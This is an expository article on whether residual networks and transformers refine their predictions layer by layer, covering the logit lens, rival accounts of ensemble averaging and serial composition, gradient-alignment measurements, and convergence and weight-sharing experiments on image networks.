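# Do residual networks refine their answers layer by layer, and when do they not?

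## What would it mean for a network to refine its answer?

A neural network is a chain of functions called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, a vector, and computes another from it, and training adjusts the weights inside the layers until the last output suits the task. In a plain network each layer's output replaces its input. A residual network adds the two together:

h_next = h + F(h)

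Here h is the vector that arrives at the layer, and F(h) is the update that the layer computes. The residual connection is the "h +", which carries the old vector past the layer unchanged. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) introduced this block for image networks, and the block soon made it practical to train networks of more than a hundred layers.

The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, uses the same connection. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a starting vector called an embedding. It then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. Every layer has two sublayers, and each adds an update to the stream. The attention sublayer brings in information from other token positions. The feed-forward sublayer works on each position separately, using two linear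 maps with a nonlinear function between them. Normalization steps rescale the vectors to a standard size. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix W_U gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself but lets layers pass information to one another. What one layer adds stays in the stream until another layer removes it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by adding the negative of what an earlier layer added. The stream also has room for information other than guesses at the next word, because embeddings and unembeddings interact mostly with a small fraction of its dimensions, leaving the rest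 free for communication between layers.

A different picture of the same vector, as a running guess, owes much to a 2020 post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*. The post introduced the logit lens, which applies the model's own final steps to the vector h_l from a middle layer l:

logit lens(h_l) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_l))

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's output. At an earlier layer, it gives the output that would result if all later layers added nothing, as the Hugging Face article *J-Space* explains. nostalgebraist tried it on a 48-layer version of the language model GPT-2. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early reading continued with "oreceptor", and later ones settled on the correct "oregressive". Readings tended to go from nonsense, through words of roughly the right kind, to better guesses, and nostalgebraist concluded that the later layers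 seem to be refining a guess. The lens is unreliable in some models, and even where its readings look sensible, they are far from enough to support that conclusion.

### Five claims in one word

Researchers now call this view the iterative inference hypothesis. *Is One Layer Enough?* (Rezaei Balef, Koshil and Eggensperger, 2026), a study of transformers that make predictions from tables of data, summarises it roughly as follows: the residual stream accumulates each layer's contribution, which suggests that each layer updates the stream to improve the prediction. The architecture guarantees this accumulation, but it is a hypothesis that training makes each layer improve the prediction. The view usually includes three more claims: the layers share one format, they take small steps along a smooth path, and the process converges.

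Additivity is the claim that holds by construction. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, applied the residual equation repeatedly and obtained, for a network of L layers,

h_L = h_0 + F_0(h_0) + F_1(h_1) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1))

so the last vector is the starting vector plus every update. Even this needs some care in image networks. The equation is only approximate for the 2015 design, which passes each sum through a further nonlinear function, and it does not hold strictly at the few points where a network changes the size of its vectors.

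Additivity doesn't limit what the updates can do. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025), a collection of hand-built transformer components, shows how to cancel a residual connection. If a feed-forward sublayer can compute a function f, then with some extra hidden units that copy the vector h and subtract it, the sublayer can produce the update f(h) − h. Adding this update to h leaves only f(h). A residual network can therefore overwrite its vector as thoroughly as a network without residual connections does.

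In a shared format, the same direction in the vector stands for the same thing at different layers. Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) made this idea precise in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*. In their account, a group of successive layers, called a stage, estimates one set of features. The first layer gives a rough estimate, and the rest improve it without changing what each feature stands for. If a_k is a feature's value after layer k and A is the value the stage is estimating, then a_k − A should average zero over the data at every layer of the stage, and the scatter around A should shrink as the estimate improves. Greff and colleagues place the boundaries between stages where an image network changes the size of its vectors, and they expect new kinds of features after each boundary. A transformer keeps one vector size throughout, so its architecture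 doesn't mark these boundaries, and finding out how many layers share a format requires measurement.

nostalgebraist's post contains the counterexample to any hope that additivity secures a shared format. Each layer could rotate the vector before doing anything else to it. The model could still perform exactly the same computation, yet the lens would return nonsense at the middle layers. The residual equation allows this, since a rotation R is just the update Rh − h. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which proposes a corrected lens, accordingly lists the use of the same coordinates in all layers as an assumption of the logit lens.

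What "improve" means is clearest in Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*. Write loss(h) for the training error that results when the output stage takes h directly as its input. For a small update,

loss(h + F(h)) ≈ loss(h) + F(h) · ∂loss/∂h

The gradient ∂loss/∂h points in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so a small update lowers the loss whenever its dot product with the gradient is negative. This condition is loose, since half of all directions satisfy it. It is also only a first-order approximation, which leaves out terms that grow with the square of the update's size, so a large update can overshoot even if it starts in a direction that lowers the loss. The measure also assumes that intermediate and final vectors share a format, because it applies an output stage trained on final vectors to intermediate ones.

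The smooth-path claim treats depth as time and each layer as a short step along a continuous curve, so a network with twice as many layers takes steps about half as long. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) call this procedural assembly in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. On a smooth curve, neighbouring steps point in nearly the same direction. The loss can also fall along a zigzag path, where each update is at a wide angle to the one before.

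The idea of convergence comes from numerical mathematics. *Can neural networks benefit from objectives that encourage iterative convergent computations?* (Lippl, Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2024) defines an iterative method as one that starts from an initial guess and repeatedly applies a transformation known to improve the estimate, so that the estimates approach the solution. Once the estimates reach the solution, further steps of the same kind don't change the answer. If a network had this property, a user could trade time for accuracy by running more steps, and a reading that had stopped changing would count as a settled answer.

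The other four claims can all be true while this one fails. Suppose the right answer is 10, the running value starts at 0, and each of ten layers adds 1. The updates are additive, and every intermediate value is an estimate on the same scale. The squared error falls at each layer, from 100 down to 0, and the path is perfectly smooth because all the updates are identical. But an eleventh layer of the same kind gives 11, a twelfth gives 12, and the error grows without limit as more layers are added. If each layer instead adds half the remaining distance to 10, the values run 5, 7.5, 8.75 and so on, and extra layers soon change almost nothing. Unlike the first network's constant updates, these depend on the remaining error.

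The ordinary training loss does not favor the converging version, because it depends only on where the vector ends up after a fixed number of layers. Lippl and colleagues illustrate this with two small residual networks trained to invert a simple function of two variables. One had separate weights in each block, and the other used the same weights in every block, so it repeated one step. Both reached the right estimate, and leaving out one block made little difference to the network with separate weights. But when the researchers repeatedly applied the last block to the final estimate, the estimate diverged in both networks, so repeating a step is evidently not enough to ensure convergence.

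### Two rivals: averaging and serial composition

Readings can improve from layer to layer without refinement. If many people independently estimate the weight of an ox, the running average of their estimates tends to get closer to the truth as more come in, even though nobody corrects anybody else. *Ensemble averaging* is the claim that layers work the same way. In Liu and colleagues' version, each layer approximates the whole transformation with its own error and contributes a small share of the total. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical remaining error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of layers.

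An older version of the idea treats a residual network as an implicit average over exponentially many shallow networks, each using only some of the layers. Greff and colleagues objected that this doesn't explain how a layer in such a subnetwork can work properly when its inputs keep changing. A shared format would explain it, so the averaging view depends on a shared format about as much as the refinement view does, and evidence for one favours neither view.

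*Serial composition* departs more sharply from the idea of a running guess, because a later layer uses an earlier layer's intermediate result, which is not itself a guess at the answer. *J-Space* uses the question of how many legs the animal that spins webs has. One way to answer is to find "spider" first and then look up the number of legs. "Spider" is not a rough version of "eight". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* points out that such results should be visible because the residual stream is a bottleneck between layers, so an intermediate state that later layers need has to be somewhere in it.

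The table compares refinement along a smooth path with its two rivals. The first three rows draw on Liu and colleagues, who use the term "compositional assembly" when layers build up levels of abstraction. This is similar to serial composition. The other rows follow from the definitions.

| Observation | Smooth refinement | Ensemble averaging | Serial composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions of neighbouring updates | similar | nearly unrelated | no general prediction |
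| Effect of adding layers | every update gets smaller | every update gets smaller | early layers stay much the same, and new ones add further steps |
| Easy inputs | work spread over the depth | work spread over the depth | the vector may stop changing early |
| Content of a middle layer | a rough answer | an average over few estimates | possibly no answer at all |
| Someone alters the vector midway | later updates push back towards the answer, if the process converges | the error remains as one among many | the answer changes to fit the altered intermediate |

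Some of these tests are weaker than they look. Unrelated updates from neighbouring layers count against a smooth path, but a network that refined its answer by zigzagging would produce them too. Removing a single layer does little to separate refinement from averaging, since both predict that the network will still work. Altering the vector is a better test, because only refinement involves a response to error. Researchers have observed later layers making up for damage to earlier ones, a behaviour they call self-repair. Rezaei Balef and colleagues count it in favour of iterative inference, but they also note that it arises when several layers do overlapping work, which is what averaging supposes. An experimenter therefore still has to determine whether the later layers are correcting an error or duplicating the earlier layers' work. The test for serial composition is clearer. If replacing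 "spider" with "ant" in the middle of the network changes the answer from eight to six, the network was using the intermediate result.

A single network can also mix these patterns. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form groups, with averaging within each group and different functions across groups. Jastrzębski and colleagues find that the same image networks contain both blocks that build new representations and blocks that refine existing ones. A single answer for a whole architecture may therefore be too coarse, and it makes more sense to ask about particular layers and inputs.

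### What additivity does not guarantee

Elhage and colleagues wrote that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure". Many researchers have taken this as support for the logit lens and for steering, which means adding a vector to the stream to change a model's behaviour. John Hewitt asks what the stream is supposed to be linear in, in his note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*.

Hewitt grants that a late vector is a plain sum of the sublayers' outputs. Put these outputs side by side as the columns of a matrix, and the late vector is that matrix times a column of ones. Now add a vector v to the stream at layer q. If the sum gave real leverage, the late vector would shift by v, or by some simple function of v. It does not, because every sublayer after q now receives a different input and computes a different output. The feed-forward sublayers and the normalization steps respond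 nonlinearly, and attention draws on other positions as well. All the later columns of the matrix change. Written out with the residual equation, the altered final vector is

h′_L = h_L + v + the sum over later layers of [F_i(h′_i) − F_i(h_i)]

The vector v reaches the end, but along with a sum of side effects that nothing in the architecture keeps small. These side effects could cancel v completely, as the construction in *The Transformer Cookbook* shows.

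Hewitt then observes that a network without residual connections is "linear" in the same sense. Its latest vector is also a weighted sum of all the layers' outputs so far, with a weight of one on the most recent and zero on the others. Linearity in this sense therefore can't justify the logit lens, because it would justify it for every neural network. The two architectures still differ, because a residual network gives earlier outputs a weight of one, and so a direct route to the end, which a network without residual connections lacks. Kaiming He and colleagues showed that the training signal has the same direct route in the opposite direction, from the last layer back to any earlier one.

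That difference may be why the methods work as well as they do. Hewitt concedes that adding vectors to the stream often changes how a model handles high-level concepts in roughly the intended way, and suggests that residual connections make it easier for gradient descent, the usual training procedure, to find functions that use the additive flow of information. nostalgebraist had offered a similar explanation for the lens. A layer that learns nothing passes its input along unchanged, so the format tends to stay the same unless there is a reason to switch, and weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, favours spreading one big change over many layers. These are conjectures about training, and a network could satisfy the residual equation even if they were false. Hewitt advises judging each method by its results rather than citing the architecture to justify it.

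## Why should a residual layer move the answer in the right direction?

Early residual networks for images kept working after parts were removed, which lent support to the refinement view. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) trained a 110-layer network to sort the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes. The network had 54 residual blocks, each a few layers with one residual connection around them. After training, they deleted one block at a time, so that the block's input passed straight to the next block. Performance barely changed, except for a modest drop when the deleted block changed the size of the vectors. When they removed any single layer from a 15-layer VGG network, an older design without residual connections, performance fell to chance.

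Removing more blocks raised the error rate only gradually. With ten of the 54 blocks gone, it was still around 20%, compared with 90% for guessing. Swapping randomly chosen pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly, although many blocks then received inputs unlike any in training. Results for language models were similar. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, deleted each of Pythia 6.9B's 32 layers in turn and found that only the first was crucial.

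If every layer built new features out of the previous layer's features, deleting a layer should leave the next one with an input it can't use, as happened with VGG. Veit and colleagues explained why residual networks tolerate such deletions by treating the networks as ensembles of shallower ones. Another explanation is that the blocks all work on the same features.

### Successive estimates of the same features

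Greff and colleagues propose that every block in a stage estimates that stage's final representation. If a block is deleted, the next one receives a rougher version of its usual input and can still do roughly its usual job. Swapping blocks does limited harm for the same reason. The larger drop at blocks that change the vector size also fits this account, since one set of features replaces another there. Greff and colleagues still expect some damage from deletion and swapping, because a network could come to depend on a particular order of refinements.

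Greff and colleagues' definition requires the error a_k − A to average zero over the data after every block, so the difference between two successive estimates, a_k − a_(k−1), must average zero too. In a residual network this difference is the update, so each feature's update should have a mean of zero. They consider this a reasonable assumption, especially in networks with batch normalization, which shifts and rescales values using their average and spread over a batch of examples.

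Greff and colleagues tested the idea on a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet photographs, using 5,000 images from the validation set. In the first three of its four stages, the average error was close to zero after every block. In the last stage, which has three blocks, the estimates were too low on average. The spread of the errors shrank from block to block in all four stages. Greff and colleagues also reproduced other researchers' pictures of what one filter responds to after successive blocks of its stage. After the first block, three of the nine image patches that activated the filter most showed light sources and six showed shiny reflections. In later blocks, eight of the nine showed reflections, so the filter seemed to have become more selective for them.

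The averages are weak evidence about whether blocks refine features. A block could replace a roundness detector with a redness detector, and the average update would still be zero if both detectors averaged zero. A block that added the same nonzero constant to every vector would have a nonzero average update without changing what any feature represents, so the last stage's deviation from zero isn't necessarily evidence against refinement.

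The shrinking spread has a different weakness, which is that random updates can also produce it. Nobody knows the value A that a stage is estimating, and the obvious stand-in is the stage's last output. The error after block k is then the negative of the sum of the remaining updates. If a stage made four independent random updates of equal variance, the variance of this error would fall from four units to three, two, one and zero. The filter pictures are more direct evidence of what a feature means, but there are only a handful of them.

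Greff and colleagues also found a task on which plain residual blocks did poorly. They tried different kinds of layers in the middle of a small language model that builds words from characters, and scored each version by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Perplexity was 92.60 with ordinary layers and 91.32 with residual layers. It fell to 79.13 with highway layers, which use learned gates to control how much of each feature to keep or replace. They suggest that the task required the network to change some features drastically depending on others, such as the type of word, while leaving the rest alone.

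This account doesn't involve the training loss, so the vectors in a stage could approach their final values without the answer improving at any layer. Jastrzębski and colleagues argued that the answer should improve too.

### From the training loss to the direction of an update

Their argument applies the first-order approximation of loss(h), the error when the final classifier reads h directly, to one block after another. If ∇loss(h) is the gradient, the last block gives

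loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_(L−1)) + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)) · ∇loss(h_(L−1))

The vector h_(L−1) is itself the sum of an earlier vector and an update, so the same step works on loss(h_(L−1)). Repeating it back to some block i gives

loss(h_L) ≈ loss(h_i) + F_i(h_i) · ∇loss(h_i) + … + F_(L−1)(h_(L−1)) · ∇loss(h_(L−1))

Training reduces the left-hand side. It can do this by making the dot products on the right negative, which means pointing the updates against the gradient. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that residual connections encourage each block to take a step that lowers the loss.

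A one-dimensional example shows why the step must be small for the approximation to hold. Let the loss be h² and start at h = 1, where the gradient is 2. For a step of −0.1, the approximation predicts a change in loss of −0.2, close to the true change of 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. A step of −2.5 also points against the gradient, but the approximation predicts a change of −5, which is impossible because the loss starts at 1 and a square can't fall below zero. The step lands at h = −1.5, where the loss is 2.25, an increase of 1.25.

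How small a step must be for the approximation to hold depends on the loss as well as on the vector. Suppose the loss is (h − 0.9)² and h = 1, which is close to the best value of 0.9. A step of −0.3 is modest compared with h, and the approximation predicts that the loss will change by −0.06. But the step overshoots the minimum, and the loss rises by 0.03. Comparing the length of an update with the length of the vector, as Jastrzębski and colleagues do, is therefore only a rough check on whether the approximation holds.

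Even with small updates, the argument doesn't guarantee that every block lowers the loss, because training acts on the sum of the changes and not on each one. If the loss at h_i is 2.0 and three blocks follow, changes of −0.4, −0.4 and −0.4 bring it to 0.8, and so do changes of −0.1, +0.5 and −1.6. The second network might use its middle block to compute something that the last block needs, and training would not penalize it for making the answer read out after that middle block worse.

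Jastrzębski and colleagues compare residual networks with gradient boosting, which builds a predictor as a sum of small models. Boosting fits each new model to the negative gradient of the loss in a separate training step, but a block in an ordinary residual network has no such target of its own.

The algebra doesn't depend on residual connections either. In a plain network whose vectors all have the same dimension, one can define F_j as the difference h_(j+1) − h_j and obtain the same sum. Residual connections make it easier for training to find small differences, since a plain layer has to learn to copy its input. The derivation therefore makes it reasonable to expect refinement where updates are small, but experiments are needed to find out where that is.

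### What the blocks did on CIFAR-10

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four kinds of residual network on CIFAR-10. The networks differ in their number of blocks and in whether other layers sit between the blocks.

| Network | Residual blocks | Update size | Effect of deleting one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 54, in three stages joined by convolution layers | no drastic peak at the start | no drastic drop |
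| Wide ResNet | 12, in three stages joined by convolution layers | no drastic peak at the start | no drastic drop |
| Single-representation | 10, with one vector size throughout | very large in the first few blocks, then small | catastrophic for the first few blocks, minimal for most later ones |
| Average-pooling | 30, in three stages joined by simple averaging | very large in the first few blocks, then small | catastrophic for the first few blocks, minimal for most later ones |

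To test the derivation, they measured the cosine between each block's update and the gradient at the block's input. A cosine of −1 means the update points directly opposite the gradient, and 0 means the two are at right angles. The average cosine was negative for every block, on both training and held-out images. It was more negative in later blocks, particularly in the two networks with the most blocks, and reached about −0.1 at the end of ResNet-110.

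The size of the updates varied much more. In the single-representation and average-pooling networks, the first few blocks made large updates, up to twice as long as the vector they were added to. Later updates were much smaller. Jastrzębski and colleagues attribute the difference between the networks to the convolution layers outside the blocks. ResNet-110 and the wide network have three such layers on the main path, which can build new features. The other two networks have only one, so their early blocks have to build new features themselves.

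Deleting blocks confirmed this division of labour. Where the early blocks were building the features, the network collapsed without them, so a residual connection doesn't by itself make a block dispensable. This qualifies the puzzle that Veit and colleagues found. The 110-layer network may have been resilient partly because some of its layers were never deleted.

The most direct test of refinement involves no approximation. Jastrzębski and colleagues attached the final classifier after each block of the last stage, where the vectors are the right size for it, and measured the accuracy. Accuracy rose gradually from block to block in all four networks. This is evidence that the blocks improve an answer in a shared format, although in networks with several stages the test covers only the last stage.

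They then looked at which images accounted for the gains in the last five blocks of ResNet-110. They called an image borderline if a shift of less than 10% in probability would change whether the network classified it correctly. The next block corrected a sizeable share of these images, but the loss increased on images that the network already classified correctly. The test set contained only 51 borderline images on average, and overall accuracy hardly changed over these blocks.

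A block can also learn a step that improves the answers for training images but makes them worse for new ones. Jastrzębski and colleagues found that the loss on training images fell steadily through the last five blocks, while the loss on test images rose after the final block. Predictions became more confident in every group of images they examined, so the final block may have made some wrong predictions more confident.

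Jastrzębski and colleagues report that residual networks both build and refine, with the early blocks tending to build and the later ones to refine. In the early blocks, an update can be twice as long as the vector it changes. A negative cosine is then weak evidence that the loss goes down, so it can't establish that these blocks refine. In the later blocks, the updates are small enough for the cosine to be more informative, and the rising accuracy is independent evidence of refinement.

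### Two gradients under one symbol

The derivation uses the gradient of the loss that results when the classifier reads h_j directly, with all later blocks skipped. Belrose and colleagues make this explicit when they restate it, defining the loss function as the final linear classifier followed by the loss. This can be called the readout gradient. Ordinary training computes something else, the backpropagated gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in h_j on the final loss after all the later blocks have run. The two are equal at the last vector, where no blocks remain. At an earlier one, as *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) explains, the backpropagated gradient is the final gradient carried back through every remaining block:

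backpropagated gradient at h_j = J_jᵀ ∇loss(h_L)

Here J_j is the Jacobian, the matrix that records how much each number in h_L changes when each number in h_j changes slightly.

Jastrzębski and colleagues used one symbol for the gradient throughout, but they can't have measured the same gradient every time. When they tracked cosines during training, they attached the classifier after each block of the last stage, which gives the readout gradient. But their main plot covers all 54 blocks of ResNet-110. The first two stages have 16 and 32 channels, while the classifier expects 64, so no readout gradient exists there. The cosines for these blocks presumably come from the backpropagated gradient, though they don't state this.

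The two gradients give very different evidence about refinement. If a block's update has a negative cosine with the readout gradient, then to first order it improves the guess the classifier would make from the block's input. A negative cosine with the backpropagated gradient means only that adding a little more of the update to the block's input would reduce the final loss. Finding "spider" on the way to "eight" could reduce the final loss in this way because later layers use the result, even if it does nothing for an early guess at the number. The early-stage cosines are therefore as compatible with serial composition as with refinement.

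The two gradients can nearly agree when the later blocks respond only weakly to changes in their input. *ROCKET* (2026), a paper on models that control robots, bounds the difference. If the Jacobian of each later block's update has a norm of at most ε, carrying a gradient back through n blocks changes it by at most e^(nε) − 1 times its length. With five blocks and ε = 0.02, this limit is about 11% of the gradient's length. With 40 blocks and ε = 0.1, it is more than 5,000%, which is too loose to show that the gradients agree.

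The condition concerns how strongly an update varies with its input, not the update's length. Agreement also requires the classifier's gradient to be similar at h_j and h_L. These requirements are easiest to satisfy near the end of a network, where Jastrzębski and colleagues also have their best evidence for refinement.

### Helping on average is not gradient descent

Jastrzębski and colleagues describe their networks as implementing gradient descent on the representation, but the cosines are too close to zero for this to be literally true. Gradient descent moves exactly against the gradient, so the cosine between its update and the gradient is −1. At a cosine of −0.1, the component along the gradient makes up only 1% of the update's squared length, and the other 99% lies in directions that leave the loss unchanged to first order.

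The pattern in language models is similar but weaker. When Belrose and colleagues repeated the measurement on Pythia 6.9B with roughly 16 million tokens of text, the cosine was negative at least 95% of the time in every layer, but its magnitude never exceeded 0.05. They compared this with random vectors of the same dimension, which is over eight million because each vector covers a whole sequence of tokens. Only one in twenty random pairs had a cosine below −0.0006, while almost all the measured cosines were below that.

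Random vectors are a lenient comparison. Belrose and colleagues report that a few dimensions often account for much of the variation in a transformer's vectors, and vectors concentrated in a few dimensions can have much larger cosines by chance. But chance alignment should not favour either sign, so the cosines' consistent negative sign is better evidence than their size. An update with a small cosine can still lower the loss noticeably, even if most of the update does something else, because the change in loss depends on the dot product, which also grows with the lengths of the two vectors.

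A more basic obstacle to gradient descent inside a network is that the gradient of the loss depends on the correct label, which the network doesn't have when it classifies an image. A block computes its update from h alone, so it can at most correct mistakes that the classifier tends to make on vectors like h. If the classifier's probabilities were already the best possible given h, no update computed from h could reduce the expected loss.

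Each block in an image network receives only the vector from the block before it, so a later vector can't contain more information about the image than an earlier one. When accuracy rises from one block to the next, the network has put information that was already there into a form that the final classifier can use. Low accuracy at an early block may mean only that the classifier can't yet use the information in that block's vector.

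## Do image networks behave like a method that converges?

When accuracy rises from block to block, the network is approaching its answer, but it might not stay there with more blocks. Lippl and colleagues examined this by comparing image networks with iterative numerical methods, starting with a problem simple enough to solve by hand.

### A block that corrects an error

Suppose x = a·z, and someone who knows x and a wants to find z. Division solves this at once, but an iterative method can also solve it by starting from an estimate ẑ and repeating the step

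new ẑ = ẑ − s · ε · (a·ẑ − x)

Here ε is the step size and s is the sign of a, +1 or −1. The bracket is the error, the difference between the x implied by the estimate and the actual x. In an example with a = 1.5, x = 3 and ε = 0.3, the first estimate is x itself. This estimate of 3 implies an x of 4.5, which is 1.5 too high, so the method lowers the estimate by 0.45 to 2.55. The next two steps give 2.30 and 2.17, approaching the true value of 2. Each step leaves 55% of the previous distance to the true value, because 1 − 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55.

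The method converges only if ε times the size of a lies between 0 and 2. With a = 3 and ε = 1, every step lands on the other side of the answer, twice as far away as before. The paper's remark that any step size up to 1 works for a linear function is true for the coefficients it uses, 1.5 and 0.75, but not for every coefficient.

One residual block can carry out the step if the vector stores both x and ẑ. The block uses the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero:

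p = ReLU(a·ẑ − x), n = ReLU(x − a·ẑ)

update to ẑ = −s·ε·p + s·ε·n, update to x = 0

In the example, p is 1.5 and n is 0 at the first step, so the update is −0.45. Once ẑ reaches 2, p and n are both 0, and further copies of the block would add nothing.

A residual network can represent a converging method, but the estimates of the small networks that Lippl and colleagues trained diverged under repetition. These networks approached the answer at a roughly constant speed and moved past it at the same speed.

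### Three measurements on trained networks

Lippl and colleagues then trained six copies of a 101-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Each copy had three stages of 16 blocks, and the networks misclassified 5.2% of the validation images. The researchers disturbed the networks in three ways and summarised each resulting error curve as an index.

| Index | Disturbance | Meaning of the values | Result |
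|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence Index | skip the rest of a stage and pass the vector to the next stage | 0: error at chance after every block; 1: error at its final level after the first block | error falls smoothly in all three stages |
| Recurrence Index | remove one block | 0: removing any block gives chance error; 1: removing an earlier block does the same damage as removing the last | close to 1 |
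| Divergence Index | apply a stage's last block up to 16 more times | higher values: extra steps raise the error more | no stage is robust, though the first holds up best |

The early readout extends the evidence for a shared format, because passing a vector to the next stage lets us test every stage. Jastrzębski and colleagues could test only the last. But the Convergence Index is hard to compare between networks of different depths, because adding blocks that do nothing changes the index without changing the computation.

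A Recurrence Index near 1 doesn't show whether a network repeats one step or has redundant steps. Removing any block except the first did almost no damage, so the damage was about equal across the rest. Ensemble averaging predicts the same result. The index also stayed near 1 in all the modified networks that the researchers trained later.

The Divergence Index tests whether a network converges on its final estimate or only approaches it, and the ordinary networks failed this test. Lippl and colleagues conclude that the blocks move towards the final estimate and then away from it. *Residual Alignment* (2024) describes a geometry that fits this account. In residual networks that generalize well, the successive vectors for one input are equally spaced along a line, whereas the steps of the converging method above shrink from 0.45 to 0.25 to 0.14.

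Repeating the last block is a harsh test, because that block was trained on vectors one step short of the end. Jastrzębski and colleagues had tried a gentler version on ResNet-110, in which they ran the last block 20 more times and scaled down its output. Without the scaling, the values in the vector exploded. With it, accuracy on the borderline images rose from 43% to 53%, a gain of about five images out of 10,000. The loss on training images fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the loss on test images rose.

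With the scaling, the updates also kept their negative cosine with the gradient through all the extra steps. The block's updates therefore still pointed in a useful direction, but their size did not shrink without the scaling.

### The cost of forcing convergence

Ordinary training does not reward convergence, so networks might do better if it did. Lippl and colleagues tested this by changing training in two ways.

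The first, soft gradient coupling, makes the blocks of a stage more alike. If Δ_t is the gradient for the weights of block t, and Δ is the average of these gradients over the stage, then training uses

(1 − λ) · Δ_t + λ · Δ

If two blocks have gradients of 1 and 3, λ = 0.5 changes them to 1.5 and 2.5, and λ = 1 changes both to 2. Blocks that start with equal weights stay equal when λ = 1, so the network applies the same step repeatedly. Smaller values of λ favour similar blocks but don't require them.

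Stronger coupling generally raised the Convergence Index and lowered the Divergence Index, except at λ = 1, where the trend broke down. It also consistently raised the error on CIFAR-10 and on Digitclutter, a task of recognising digits that partly cover one another. A benefit on Digitclutter had been plausible because earlier work found that recurrent connections help on that task. Tests on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and smaller training sets gave no evidence of a benefit either. For λ = 0.5 and 0.9, wider networks lost less accuracy. Wider networks also converged better and made fewer errors at every coupling strength. Among networks of equal size, the researchers found no clear link between convergence and accuracy.

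The second change, spectral normalization, limits how strongly a block's output can respond to its input. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all x and y. An exact value is hard to compute, so the researchers used an upper bound L̂, the product of the largest amounts by which the block's linear operations can stretch a vector. They then divided the block's output by a factor c:

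f̃ = f / c, with c = max(L̂/μ, 1)

(The paper prints the fraction as μ/L̂, but its description of c requires L̂/μ.) They set μ to 0.95, which keeps the Lipschitz constant of f̃ below 1, and built two kinds of network:

properly convergent: new z = x + f̃(z)

improperly convergent: new z = z + f̃(z)

In the properly convergent network, x is the vector that entered the stage. If all blocks share weights, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that z approaches a single point that depends on x. The guarantee is weak over a short stage, since up to 44% of the initial distance could remain after 16 blocks (0.95^16 ≈ 0.44). This design also does not keep a running sum, because each step adds its output to x and discards the previous z.

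The improperly convergent network keeps the running sum and is not guaranteed to converge. For example, a block that always adds 1 has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but repeating it increases z without limit. In practice, both kinds of network had a Divergence Index of almost zero.

Lippl and colleagues trained these networks only on CIFAR-10. The constraint raised the error of the improperly convergent networks at every width and coupling, except that a fully coupled network with 16 channels in its first stage did equally well with and without it. The properly convergent networks tended to do slightly worse still. Among networks with the constraint, more weight sharing did not raise the error further.

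The researchers infer that the freedom not to converge contributes to the high accuracy of ordinary residual networks. But L̂ can be far above the true Lipschitz constant, and spectral normalization then weakens blocks much more than convergence requires, which may cause the added error. The researchers also acknowledge that their two methods may be the wrong ones or may need a different training procedure.

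### Repeating one block through the whole depth

Liao and Poggio (2016) had studied full weight sharing well before these experiments. In *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, they pointed out that a residual network with the same weights in every block is a recurrent network that applies a single step repeatedly. They conjectured that deep residual networks work well because they approximate recurrent computations. Their shared-weight network for ImageNet had 8.4 million weights, compared with 29.1 million in the ordinary network, and kept most of its performance.

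One of Liao and Poggio's results looks like convergence. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to repeat its first-stage block ten times, and it still worked well when they tested it with 4 to 20 repetitions. Accuracy even seemed to improve slightly just above ten. They note that nothing guarantees convergence if the repetitions continue indefinitely. Their test result conflicts less with the overshoot than it first appears to, because Lippl and colleagues found that the first stage was the most robust to extra steps.

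Sharing weights requires care with batch normalization. When Jastrzębski and colleagues shared all blocks from the fifth onwards in each stage of ResNet-110, the values in the vectors and the gradients both exploded before training began. Repeating a block compounds any amplification, so a factor of 1.2 applied 13 times becomes more than 10. The shared network fitted the training images about as well as a 38-layer network with a similar number of weights, but did worse on new images.

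Their most important fix was to keep separate batch-normalization statistics for each step. They also gave each step its own learned shift and scale, with the scale initialized at 0.1. Test error then fell to 6.62%, compared with 6.99% for the 38-layer network. Liao and Poggio had also found separate statistics necessary. Many "shared" networks therefore still contain something specific to each step.

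*The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared shared and separate weights in several families of image networks, again with separate normalization in those that used batch normalization. *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision Transformers for Image Recognition* (Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues, 2026) tested bViT, a vision transformer that applies one identical block, including its normalization, at every step. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and treats them as tokens.

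| Study | Network and data | Weights in millions, shared / separate | Error, shared / separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jastrzębski and colleagues | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 0.57 / 1.73 | 6.62% / 6.13% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | like ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 3.56 / 11.2 | 6.01% / 5.31% |
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | like ResNet-18, house numbers (SVHN) | 3.56 / 11.2 | 3.96% / 4.52% |
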